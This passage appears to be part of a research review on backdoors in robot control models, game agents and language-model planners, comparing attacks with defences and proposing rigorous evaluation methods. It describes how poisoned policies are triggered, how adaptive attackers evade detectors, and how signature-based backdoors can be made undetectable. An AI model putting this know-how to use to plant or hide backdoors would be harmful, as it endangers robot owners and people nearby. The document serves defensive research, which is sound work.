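Huang and colleagues tested no defence against DGBA. One option would be to use the lidar, which the attacker can't reach. In one version of the attack, the patch makes the robot drive straight into an obstacle, which the lidar can still detect. The robot's top speed is 0.22 metres per second and the lidar scans about seven times a second, so the robot moves at most about 3 centimetres between scans. A fixed rule that stops the wheels when an obstacle is too close would probably prevent the collision, whatever the trigger looked like. The rule would not help when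 the patch makes the robot stop or take a wrong turn into open space.

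## Where defences have been tested and why they trail the attacks

Most defences have been tested against only a few backdoors, usually in a simulator and usually against attackers who did not try to evade them. The table compares these tests. An attack counts as new to a defence if the developers did not design the defence around it. "None found" means that no such test turned up, though one may exist.

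| Case and environment | Triggers | Defences tested | Attack new to the defence | Adaptive attacker | Defence on a physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single game agents (Atari, MiniGrid) | Image patch, missing tile, lava pattern | Filter, activation analysis, BIRD, SHINE, BehaviorGuard, PolicyGuard, Plan2Cleanse | InfrectroRL defeated BIRD and SHINE | Defeated the filter; failed against PolicyGuard | None found |
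| Two-player games (MuJoCo) | Opponent's moves | PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse, PolicyGuard, BehaviorGuard, BIRD, SHINE | Variants of BackdooRL only | Evaded PolicyCleanse with a weaker attack; failed against PolicyGuard | None found |
| Cooperating teams (games such as StarCraft) | Texture, enemy unit's movements | BehaviorGuard, BIRD, SHINE, STRIP, activation clustering | BIRD detected 2 of 9 BLAST models | None found | None found |
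| Language-model planners (simulated driving and households) | Phrase, scene, object | ONION, clean notes, activation clustering, fine-tuning, command check | General methods, with mixed results | None found | Command check on a small car |
| Robot teams that exchange messages | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| VLAs made to fail (LIBERO) | Patch, mug, stick | TrustVLA, TMT, compression, noise, weight auditing | ReDiffuser caught every BadVLA rollout | Failed against TrustVLA in one small test | TrustVLA |
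| VLAs that pursue the attacker's aim (LIBERO, desktop arms) | Object, red dot, word, checkerboard | TMT, TrustVLA, Bera, language-model judge | TrustVLA missed most GoBA and DropVLA rollouts | Evaded a data filter | TMT, Bera |
| Newer VLA attacks (LIBERO, physical arms) | Joint position, combined cues | Fine-pruning, compression, STRIP, Isolation Forest | General methods, which mostly failed | None found | Recordings from an arm |
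| Learned navigation (wheeled robots) | Patch on the floor | None found | None found | None found | None found |

TrustVLA, by Fu and colleagues, is the only defence in the table with a result in each of the last three columns. It withstood a small adaptive test and restored much of a physical arm's ability, but it failed against attacks its developers had not studied. Defences for game agents have been tested against more adaptive attackers, probably because retraining a game agent takes little compute, but none has been tested in a physical trial.

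### How many papers there are on each side

Liu and colleagues list 58 attacks and 61 defences up to 15 August 2026. These totals cover all security research on robots and other embodied agents that use foundation models, including jailbreaks, sensor spoofing and network intrusions, so they do not show how backdoor defences compare with backdoor attacks. The backdoor rows below come from counting the individual entries in their tables.

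| Subject | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| All embodied security | 58 | 61 |
| Model and data supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| Backdoors | 14 | 3 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Backdoors in communication between robots | 0 | 0 |

The supply-chain row looks nearly balanced only because it combines different problems. Fourteen of its 16 attacks involve backdoors, counting the AttackVLA benchmark, which also covers other attacks. Of the remaining two, one tests whether a recording was in a model's training data and the other steals security keys from ROS 2.

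Of the 12 defences, only TrustVLA, Bera and the command check by Xie and Wei-Kocsis are specific to backdoors. The rest include safety training and ways of merging models. *VLA-Forget* (2026), for example, removes an unwanted behaviour from a robot model, but the defender must first specify the behaviour, which requires knowing what the backdoor does.

A count of three understates the available protection. Several attack papers also test defences, and Liu and colleagues list most of those papers only as attacks. General safety monitors may also help, since 46 of the 61 defences cover the commands a model sends to the robot. A limit on the arm's force applies whether a backdoor or an ordinary error causes the movement, but it would not stop a GoBA robot from gently moving the wrong box.

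The balance between attacks and defences is different for game agents, which the survey leaves out. *Plan2Cleanse* compares nine defences, including itself. Eight handle triggers in the observation, and four handle triggers in an opponent's moves. In two-player games, researchers have tested at least six defences against essentially one attack.

Defences in robotics are therefore "far behind" attacks in number of papers, but those for game agents are not. Defences in both fields are far behind in coverage, because most have been tested against few kinds of attack.

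The gap between the numbers of attacks and defences may be closing. In the survey, eight of the 14 backdoor attacks are dated 2025 and all three defences are dated 2026. At least six defences appeared between February and October 2026: Bera in February, *Plan2Cleanse* and *BehaviorGuard* in May, *PolicyGuard* in June, TrustVLA in July and *TMT* in October. Half are for game agents and half for robot models.

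Defences trail attacks partly because a defence needs an attack to work against. BadVLA appeared in May 2025, nine months before Bera, and GoBA appeared a year before *TMT*.

*ADE*, published in November 2026, removes backdoors from world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next so that an agent can plan. In simulated MuJoCo tasks, some triggers had made the model predict false rewards of 95 to 97 points. *ADE* reduced these errors to 0.25 points or less without further training. Three attack papers came out in the same month: FlipVLA by Zhao and colleagues, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, and *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, which, according to its full title, succeeds with only 1% poisoning.

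### No fixed label to search for

Trigger inversion is easiest when the defender knows which output to look for, and two results are consistent with this. Neural Cleanse succeeded on the targeted Breakout agent but not on the untargeted one. In robot tests by Li and colleagues, UNICORN, another trigger-inversion method, rarely restored the drink-can task.

In games, *PolicyCleanse* and *Plan2Cleanse* avoid the problem by searching for moves that lower the suspect agent's reward. A VLA that learned by copying demonstrations has no reward at each step. A simulator can check whether the robot completed its task, but one yes-or-no result per rollout gives a search little guidance.

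But the missing label is not always the obstacle. DropVLA has a fixed target because its trigger always opens the gripper, so a defender could search for inputs that open it at the wrong moment. None of the 11 detectors in the *TMT* comparison does this. Run-time detectors do not need to reconstruct the trigger, so the missing label can't explain why they fail.

### Triggers that extend over time

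A trigger that takes several steps is harder to reconstruct than one in a single image. In the *BehaviorGuard* experiments, BIRD restored 88% of the lost performance on average against ordinary attacks, but 74% when a patch moved around the screen over four steps. SHINE's average fell from 107% to 88%. The comparison is imperfect because some of the ordinary attacks were in two-player games, where the trigger is already a sequence of moves.

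Both defences had more difficulty with an attack that limits its changes to the rewards than with timing. *PolicyCleanse* and *Plan2Cleanse* found many of the move sequences used as triggers in two-player games, so a defender with a simulator can sometimes find longer triggers.

This cause explains little about robot models, because the visual triggers of BadVLA, GoBA and DropVLA all fit in a single camera image. Attacks such as SilentDrift spread the damage, rather than the trigger, over time.

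### Unfamiliar tasks that look like triggers

*TMT*, which tested detectors on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, provides the strongest evidence for any of the proposed causes. The table gives the trigger detection rate followed by the false alarm rate for GoBA attacks on OpenVLA-OFT.

| Detector | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | AUC, familiar | AUC, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 85.8% / 3.4% | 0.57% / 37.43% | 0.972 | 0.189 |
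| LogpZO | 99.6% / 11.6% | 0.29% / 41.43% | 0.985 | 0.138 |
| DeDe | 66.8% / 5.0% | 2.0% / 6.86% | 0.906 | 0.631 |
| STRIP | 80.4% / 3.0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.949 | 0.940 |

RND and LogpZO usually scored clean rollouts of unfamiliar tasks as more suspicious than triggered rollouts, so their AUCs fell far below 0.5. This is probably because GoBA makes the robot perform much the same motion every time, whereas a new task may require movements that weren't in the detector's training data.

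STRIP, by contrast, failed because its alarm threshold was in the wrong place. Its AUC hardly changed, so its scores still separated triggered rollouts from clean ones, and a better threshold might have made it work.

The detectors also trained on ten tasks in one condition and three in the other, so some of the drop may come from too little variety in the training data. Even so, this cause has direct support, and it matters for any robot whose owner gives it new jobs.

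Collecting clean rollouts for every new job would help, but someone must confirm that they are clean. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that a system may store the outcome of an attack as legitimate experience. A detector that learned from such a record could accept the attack as normal.

### Little time for each query

STRIP and TeCo were too slow for the physical arm in *TMT* because they query the policy repeatedly for each image. An OpenVLA query takes roughly 110 milliseconds, so a detector that made 20 extra queries would delay the robot by more than two seconds.

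Slow defences are also a problem in games. In the *BehaviorGuard* tests, 1,000 Atari games took about 77 minutes with the filter by Bharti and colleagues, compared with 13.75 minutes for an undefended agent.

But speed doesn't explain most of the failures. STRIP and TeCo had all the time they needed in the simulator, yet they caught only 4% and 5.71% of GoBA rollouts on unfamiliar tasks. The other nine detectors were fast enough for the arm. Scoring TMT's tokens at eight points instead of one took about eight times as long and didn't improve detection. The time limit also doesn't apply to inspection or purification before use.

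### Too few poisoned models to test on

If poisoned models are expensive to make and researchers rarely share them, defenders will have few on which to test their methods. The size of existing tests fits this explanation. Guo and colleagues tested *PolicyCleanse* on 200 backdoored game agents, whereas the main comparison in *TMT* covers three attacks on one robot model. Some methods need a large collection of models to work. *Plan2Cleanse* describes a detector by Acharya and colleagues (2023) that learns to recognise backdoors from a labelled set of clean and backdoored agents.

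Making a poisoned model does not seem too expensive. GoBA and DropVLA both worked with very few poisoned recordings. Most of the cost is probably the computing power for fine-tuning, which a laboratory that can train a defence for a large robot model can usually afford.

Limited sharing of poisoned models is the least certain of the proposed causes, because the evidence for it is indirect and no one has counted how many attack papers release their models. The two papers that disagree about weight auditing on INFUSE may have used different poisoned models, and testing on a shared model would settle the disagreement.

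### One working trigger is enough

An attacker can try several triggers and keep whichever one escapes detection. Suppose a detector catches each of 20 possible triggers with a probability of 90%, and its errors are independent. The chance that at least one trigger escapes is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

Real triggers resemble one another, so the errors would not be fully independent and the chance would probably be lower. An attacker may also have to change very little to evade a defence, as happened with the GoBA data filter.

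Someone testing a robot before use also has to put it in a situation where a trigger would cause harm. In their survey of world models, Liu and colleagues point out that a trigger can be harmless in one state and hazardous in another. A command to open the gripper does nothing if the gripper is already open, but it is dangerous if the robot is holding a knife above someone's hand. Testing the robot with every object while it stays in one safe position could therefore miss a backdoor that depends on its position.

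This advantage is smaller once the robot is working, because a run-time detector only has to recognise the trigger the attacker actually uses. Evading detection can also weaken an attack, as it did in the *PolicyGuard* tests.

One successful trigger is enough for an attack paper, whereas a defence has to work against many before anyone can rely on it. This advantage for attackers explains the defences' weak coverage better than it explains the small number of defence papers. It can't explain why robot defences in particular are behind, because attackers of image classifiers have the same advantage.

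### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Better engineering will not remove every obstacle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are beyond any practical inspection. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test $D$ can distinguish the backdoored model $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained one, $h$:

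$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon(n).$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, which roughly corresponds to the length of the attacker's secret key. As $n$ grows, $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^k$ for any fixed $k$.

Their most general construction uses a digital signature, the same tool that proves who sent a message. The attacker divides each input into a main part $m$ and some inconspicuous digits $s$, and builds the model

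$$\tilde{h}(m, s) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's output} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } m, \\ h(m, s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a camera image, $s$ could be the last binary digits of the pixel values, where people cannot see a change. Someone with the secret key can activate the backdoor by signing any image, but an inspector without the key would have to forge a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible number of trial queries will reveal the backdoor. The proof covers classifiers, but the construction does not seem to need a label as its output, so it should also work for a policy that turns an image into an action.

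An inspector who can read the model might notice the signature check. The proofs for this stronger inspector cover much simpler models, such as a linear classifier on fixed random features or a network with a single hidden layer and random weights. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve efficiently. They do not cover a VLA with billions of trained weights.

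The theorem therefore doesn't explain why current defences trail. BadVLA has no such guarantee, and several detectors caught it easily. The theorem does limit the assurance a buyer can get from querying a model before use. It is less relevant to physical triggers, because a signature needs exact digits and camera noise would probably destroy them, so the attacker would have to control the image stream.

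Defences that act during a rollout have an advantage over inspection because a running robot receives a triggered input as soon as the attack begins, while an inspector has none to study. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed one such defence, which adds random noise to every input. It can disable the backdoor if the defender knows a limit on how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows about the noise can choose a larger change, and noise strong enough to hide that change may make the model useless.

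Noise did not disable BadVLA's red mug trigger, but BadVLA leaves strong traces in the model's internal signals. A signature backdoor is well hidden but fragile. The 2022 proofs do not provide a trigger that is both hidden from someone who can read a VLA's weights and robust enough to work through a real camera.

Recovery also doesn't require the defender to prove that a backdoor exists. For example, a lidar rule can stop a wheeled robot near an obstacle without that proof.

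## What a defence evaluation should require

No defence for robot models has yet passed a test that combines a range of unfamiliar attacks, a determined attacker who knows the defence, and a physical robot. Such a test should begin with the parts that are easiest to run, so that a weak defence fails before anyone has to set up a robot arm.

### State what each side knows and controls

A detection rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the attacker could do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities it lists include control over the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs at test time. Developers could describe the attack under each of these categories before they run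 any experiment.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, uses coarser terms. In a white-box setting, attacker and defender both have full access to the model and its training. In a black-box setting, both have very limited access, and every other arrangement is grey-box. The grey-box label is too vague on its own because it would cover many robot studies, including some with a data supplier who adds five recordings and others with a service that controls the whole training run.

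*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) is more precise about the attacker, who knows the clean dataset and the model architecture but cannot interfere with training once the victim has the poisoned data. This assumption would suit a robot owner who trains a model on downloaded demonstrations, but not one who buys a finished model, because the seller may have done the training.

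Developers should also list what the defender needs and when it becomes available. If a detector needs a confirmed backdoor incident, as part of *TMT* does, they should report separate results for the period before the first incident. Liu and colleagues recommend recording the size of the trusted computing base, which is all the parts of a system that must behave as intended for the defence to work. If a language model checks the robot's plans, the list should include that model and its source of information about the scene.

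### Fix the threshold on clean data

Developers should divide their clean rollouts into three groups. They train the detector on the first, set the alarm threshold on the second and measure false alarms on the third. They should keep each rollout in one group, because neighbouring images from the same rollout are nearly identical. They should then keep the threshold fixed, because a real defender has no triggered rollouts to tune it on.

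The threshold has to suit whole rollouts. With a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each of 60 independent queries, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{60} \approx 5.8\%.$$

A robot that performs 200 tasks a day would then raise about 12 false alarms a day. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% per rollout would require a rate of about 0.017% per query. Because real queries are not independent, setting the threshold from the highest score in each clean rollout, as *TMT* does, is safer. This requires many rollouts, because with only 50, an estimate of the 99th percentile depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores.

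The third group has to be large as well. If the true false alarm rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no alarms in $n$ independent rollouts would be $0.99^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The developers therefore need 299 clean rollouts without an alarm, or 473 in total if one alarm occurs. Both figures come from a one-sided calculation. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval would fall below 1% only after 381 rollouts without an alarm.

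These numbers apply only to the conditions tested. Three hundred repetitions of one task in one room are weak evidence of how a robot will behave in a busy kitchen. The clean rollouts should include unfamiliar tasks, new objects, changes in lighting and ordinary accidents such as a dropped cup.

### Hide the test models from the developers

The best precedent for testing on unfamiliar backdoors is TrojAI, a US government research programme that began work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme's evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In most rounds, they published one set of models for developers and kept a test set and a holdout set secret. Developers submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran on the secret models without an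 internet connection.

The holdout set was necessary because teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours. A team that keeps adjusting its detector in response to the test score will gradually fit it to the test models, even without seeing them.

Four of the programme's rounds used reinforcement-learning agents, with 1,912 models in all.

| Environment | Trigger | Public models | Test models | Holdout models |
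|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Altered values in the agent's observation | 238 | 238 | 238 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Five lava squares in a cross | 222 | 296 | 296 |
| Colorful Memory | A pattern of wall colours | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Safety Gymnasium | Movements of nearby objects | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The Safety Gymnasium round is the closest to robotics. A simulated wheeled agent uses lidar to find a target and avoid an obstacle while other objects wander around. If those objects flank the agent or follow it in a certain way, the backdoored agent drives towards the obstacle.

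A similar programme for robot models should withhold whole kinds of attack, trigger, task and robot model, because extra rollouts with a familiar trigger would only make an existing result more precise. Evaluators should also vary how they train the poisoned models, because Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were very sensitive to learning rates, the length of training and the type of trigger.

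Some of the hidden backdoors should be unreliable. The TrojAI evaluators took detectors developed for strong backdoors and ran them on models with weaker ones. On question-answering models, the median AUC fell by less than 0.05. On a small set of larger language models, four detectors with a perfect AUC on strong backdoors varied widely on weaker ones, and the worst did about as well as guessing. A robot that drops a knife in one triggered rollout out of five is still dangerous, so a test that includes only reliable backdoors could miss a serious weakness in a defence.

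Research on image classifiers shows the risk of testing defences on the same few datasets. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of defences had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of small images, and about 20% on the much harder ImageNet-1K. When they ran 16 defences on ImageNet-1K, only Metasift stopped the attacks while preserving the model's accuracy. Robotics researchers could make the same mistake by relying too heavily on the LIBERO benchmark.

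Evaluations should include easy tests as well as hard ones. In the same experiments, BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, still had an ASR of 93.8% against a defence called Incompatibility Clustering.

*BackdoorBench* (2024) shows how researchers could share the work. It tests 16 defences against 12 attacks under various settings, for 11,492 combinations in all, and provides common code, a leaderboard and a collection of models. Shared models would help settle disagreements like the one over weight auditing and INFUSE. Evaluations would still need hidden models, because developers will tune their defences to the public ones.

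### Let an attacker study the defence

Evaluators who use a fixed set of hidden models make the backdoors before they see the defence, so they can't tailor the backdoors to it. A separate team should therefore receive the finished defence and try to beat it. The TrojAI software packages would suit this purpose because the programme designed them to remain usable after the competition and to be retrained on new models.

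About 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed had been considered against an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), so their introduction is wrong to say that such tests almost never happen. But a paper can count towards these figures after one weak adaptive attack, so the quality of the attack matters too.

An evaluation should assume that the attacker knows the defence's code, the kind of clean data the defender uses and the rule for setting the threshold. The defender may keep random choices secret, as in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025). That paper's defence switches parts of a model according to a plan found by a search. When the attacker trains a backdoor to survive one known plan, the defender repeats the search with a different random seed and uses another plan. This helped in the paper's tests, but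 a stronger attacker could run the search many times and train against all the resulting plans together.

An adaptive attack, like any attack used to test a defence, must work when there is no defence. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* includes an attack that slows the learning of poisoned examples, because the defence relies on a model learning them early. The paper reports that this attack still planted a backdoor, with an attack success rate of 99.99%.

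The attacker should then try to evade the defence at several strengths. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests its detector against a trigger that contains features of the class the attacker wants the model to choose. The detector remained effective as the share of those features was increased to 0.8. A robot test could similarly increase the weight of the training term that hides a backdoor's internal signals until either the detector misses the backdoor or the backdoor stops working. The two values that Fu and colleagues tried for TrustVLA are too few to find that point.

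An evaluation should also test rival defences against attackers who adapt to them. According to *TED-LaST* (2025), an adaptive attacker can get around STRIP by changing how varied the model's outputs are, and around TeCo by making the model respond consistently to different kinds of image corruption. Both are baselines in the *TMT* comparison. A new detector that beats them on ordinary attacks might do no better than they do when each defence faces an attacker who adapts to it.

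Besides keeping the suspicion score low, an attacker could make the robot finish the harmful action before the alarm, or cause so many false alarms that the operator switches the detector off.

### Report all the results at one threshold

An evaluation should measure clean success, detection, false alarms, delay, recovery and running time on the same version of the defence with the same settings. Otherwise, developers could report a high detection rate from a sensitive setting and a low false alarm rate from a less sensitive one.

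The false alarm rate matters especially because triggers are probably rare. Take *TMT*'s results for GoBA on unfamiliar tasks, an 83.43% detection rate and an 8.57% false alarm rate, and suppose that one rollout in 1,000 contains a trigger. In 100,000 rollouts, the detector would flag about 83 of the 100 triggered ones and about 8,561 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is

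$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.8343}{0.001 \times 0.8343 + 0.999 \times 0.0857} \approx 1\%.$$

The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of the alarms to be real. Showing a rate that low would take about 3,600 clean rollouts without an alarm, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly feasible on a physical arm.

How much this matters depends on what follows an alarm. A robot that stops and waits for a person after an alarm would do so in about one clean rollout in 12. If the alarm instead starts a harmless half-second repair, the same rate might be acceptable. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a defence intervenes. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an assumption, so developers should repeat the calculation for several rates.

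TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams soon learned to avoid the penalty by never giving a probability close to 0 or 1. The programme later made AUC its main measure, to focus on how well a detector separated clean models from backdoored ones. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports both and calls cross-entropy the harder test, since it also measures whether the probabilities are realistic. A robot has to act on an alarm, so its detector needs a good threshold as well as a good AUC.

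The average delay ignores rollouts in which the alarm never sounded, so a better safety measure would be the share of all triggered rollouts in which the alarm came after the trigger appeared and before the first serious harm. Missed rollouts and late alarms would then both count as failures. The developers would have to define serious harm in advance, for example as a collision above a certain force.

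For defences that repair a model, TrojAI used a combined score called fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}.$$

In robotics, fidelity could be calculated with clean success instead of accuracy. Safe Prompting, the instruction that reduced both BackdoorVLA's success and the robot's normal success to zero, would then have a fidelity of 0. But fidelity can't replace the recovery rate. With a goal-based ASR, a defence that halts the robot whenever the trigger appears could have a perfect fidelity of 1, although the robot completes no triggered tasks. A fidelity of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because the defence could have halved the ASR or removed the backdoor but halved clean success.

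Abad and colleagues found that papers rarely report running time. They recommend measuring it with and without the defence on the same hardware. For a robot, the slowest queries matter as well as the average, since one late response may cause a collision.

### Test a model without a backdoor

Every experiment should include a model trained the same way on clean data. Its success rate is the baseline for measuring how much the poisoning and the defence each reduce the model's skill.

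The unpoisoned model also shows whether a detector responds to the backdoor or just to an unfamiliar object. Evaluators can run both models with and without the trigger object, after calibrating the detector separately on each. If $A$ is the share of rollouts with an alarm, the part due to the backdoor is

$$\left(A_{\text{poisoned, object}} - A_{\text{poisoned, no object}}\right) - \left(A_{\text{clean, object}} - A_{\text{clean, no object}}\right).$$

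Suppose the detector flags 85% of the poisoned model's rollouts with the object and 5% without it, a difference of 80 percentage points. If it flags 65% and 5% of the clean model's rollouts, the object alone accounts for 60 of those points and the backdoor for only 20. The detector would still catch the attack, but it would probably also raise false alarms when someone put a new object on the table.

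Testing methods that inspect a model before use requires many clean models. TrojAI's detectors often flagged models that nobody had tampered with. Some of these had learned false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a backdoor. Others made many mistakes. The evaluators tried to make all their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that a detector couldn't succeed by finding the badly trained ones. Makers of a robot test should do the same, because a clumsy policy may look suspicious for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

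Testing a defence on a clean model can also reveal harm from the defence itself. For models without a backdoor, TrojAI set the first part of the fidelity score to 1, so the score measured only how much skill the model kept. Most buyers will presumably have a clean model, so this result is the most relevant to them. In most of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, the developers did not discuss it.

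### From a simulator to a guarded robot

Liu and colleagues propose three levels of testing. The first uses standard simulators, which allow thousands of repetitions and an exact record of each one. The AttackVLA benchmark could supply some of the attacks, since it already runs several under one protocol. Liu and colleagues want a unified benchmark to cover more, including corrupted memory, false information about the state of the world and attacks that spread between agents. It would compare all attacks on the same set of tasks, which the robot can complete when it is not under attack. It would also record the model's output, the plan, the actions and the physical result, which would show at which stage a defence worked or failed.

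The second level tests whether the results hold under realistic sensing. For a visual backdoor, researchers could photograph the real trigger from many angles and distances, under different lights and partly hidden, and feed the images to the policy while the arm is switched off. They would then check whether the trigger still works and whether the detector still flags it. If the trigger no longer works, a lack of detections on those images doesn't show whether the detector is effective. For a trigger in the joint positions, the test would use realistic sensor errors instead of photographs.

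At the third level, a physical robot runs the whole control loop. Liu and colleagues recommend a safety cage, low speed and force, soft targets and an emergency stop that does not depend on the system under test. The policy may respond differently to a foam knife than to a real one, so evaluators must first check that the undefended robot still carries out the attack with the foam knife.

A physical test with 30 rollouts per condition is too small to establish a low false alarm rate, so it should mainly be used to check whether the simulator's predictions hold. If a detector has a false alarm rate of 0.5% in simulation but raises three false alarms in 30 physical rollouts, the simulated rate is clearly wrong for the test room.

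### Extra measures for teams

A test should report how often the defence identifies the backdoored robot and how often it flags a clean one, because the operator needs to know which robot to stop. In a team of eight with one backdoored robot, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The chance of a false alarm also grows with team size. If each of eight clean robots has an independent 1% chance of being flagged during a job, the chance that at least one is flagged is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 7.7%.

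An evaluation should vary the number of backdoored team members. In a team of eight, these could be any of 8 individuals, 28 pairs or 56 groups of three. Testing all 92 arrangements may be unnecessary if the robots are identical, but they often have different positions or jobs. Liu and colleagues say threat models should include robots that collude. Reese and colleagues point out that agents might coordinate to hide a backdoor or divide the harmful behaviour among themselves, although TrojAI explored multi-agent backdoors only briefly.

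To measure how far the harm spreads, evaluators can run the same job twice with the same random seed, once with the trigger and once without. They then count the clean members that fail or behave dangerously only in the triggered run. Liu and colleagues call for research on this infection radius and on recovery time, which could be the time from the first harm until the team is working normally again. Evaluators need more than one pair of runs, because a small change early in a job can alter everything that follows. A third run, in which the backdoored robot breaks down, would separate the harm it spreads from the effect of losing its work.

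The last measure is how well the team works after the defence isolates a member. Suppose eight clean robots complete 96% of their deliveries, seven clean robots complete 90%, and a team of eight completes 82% after the defence isolates its backdoored member. Losing a robot accounts for 6 percentage points of the 14-point drop. The other 8 come from harm before the isolation or from lasting disruption, which a better defence might prevent. The test should also include cases where the defence isolates the wrong robot, which removes a useful member and leaves the backdoored one active.

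### Cost, danger and the release of poisoned models

A full evaluation would take a long time. Five attacks, three triggers and three robot models require 45 poisoned models. Running 299 clean and 299 triggered rollouts on each makes 26,910 rollouts. At one minute per rollout, a single machine would need about 19 days to test one defence, plus the time to train the models. By comparison, Abad and colleagues used more than 170 days of computing time for 2,798 successful experiments on image classifiers. On a physical arm, 299 clean rollouts at two minutes each would take about ten hours, plus the time to reset the scene.

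A small laboratory that cannot afford all of this could test in stages and stop at the first clear failure. Laboratories could also share a set of hidden models to spread the cost of training. But sharing has limits, since even TrojAI, a government programme, had to economise on large models. One of its language-model rounds had only 12 public and 12 hidden models, and four teams tied with a perfect AUC. A robot programme with so few models could identify poor detectors but might not be able to rank the good ones.

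The physical danger is easier to manage. Researchers can test the most harmful behaviour in simulation and use a harmless version on the robot, such as moving the wrong sponge. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a detector might respond differently to a sudden blow than to a gentle movement. Any fast or forceful test would still need the safety cage and the independent emergency stop.

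If evaluators release poisoned robot models, someone could put one into a working robot by mistake or on purpose, and attackers could use the collection to practise evading detectors. Evaluators can reduce these risks by keeping the test models on their own servers and running the submitted defences there, as TrojAI did. They could publish a smaller set of clearly labelled models whose triggers have harmless effects.

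Keeping the models hidden also prevents outsiders from checking whether the backdoors work and whether the supposedly clean models are clean. An independent laboratory could audit the hidden set, and the evaluators could publish the triggers and full results after each round. They would then need new models for the next round, so the programme would need continuing funding.
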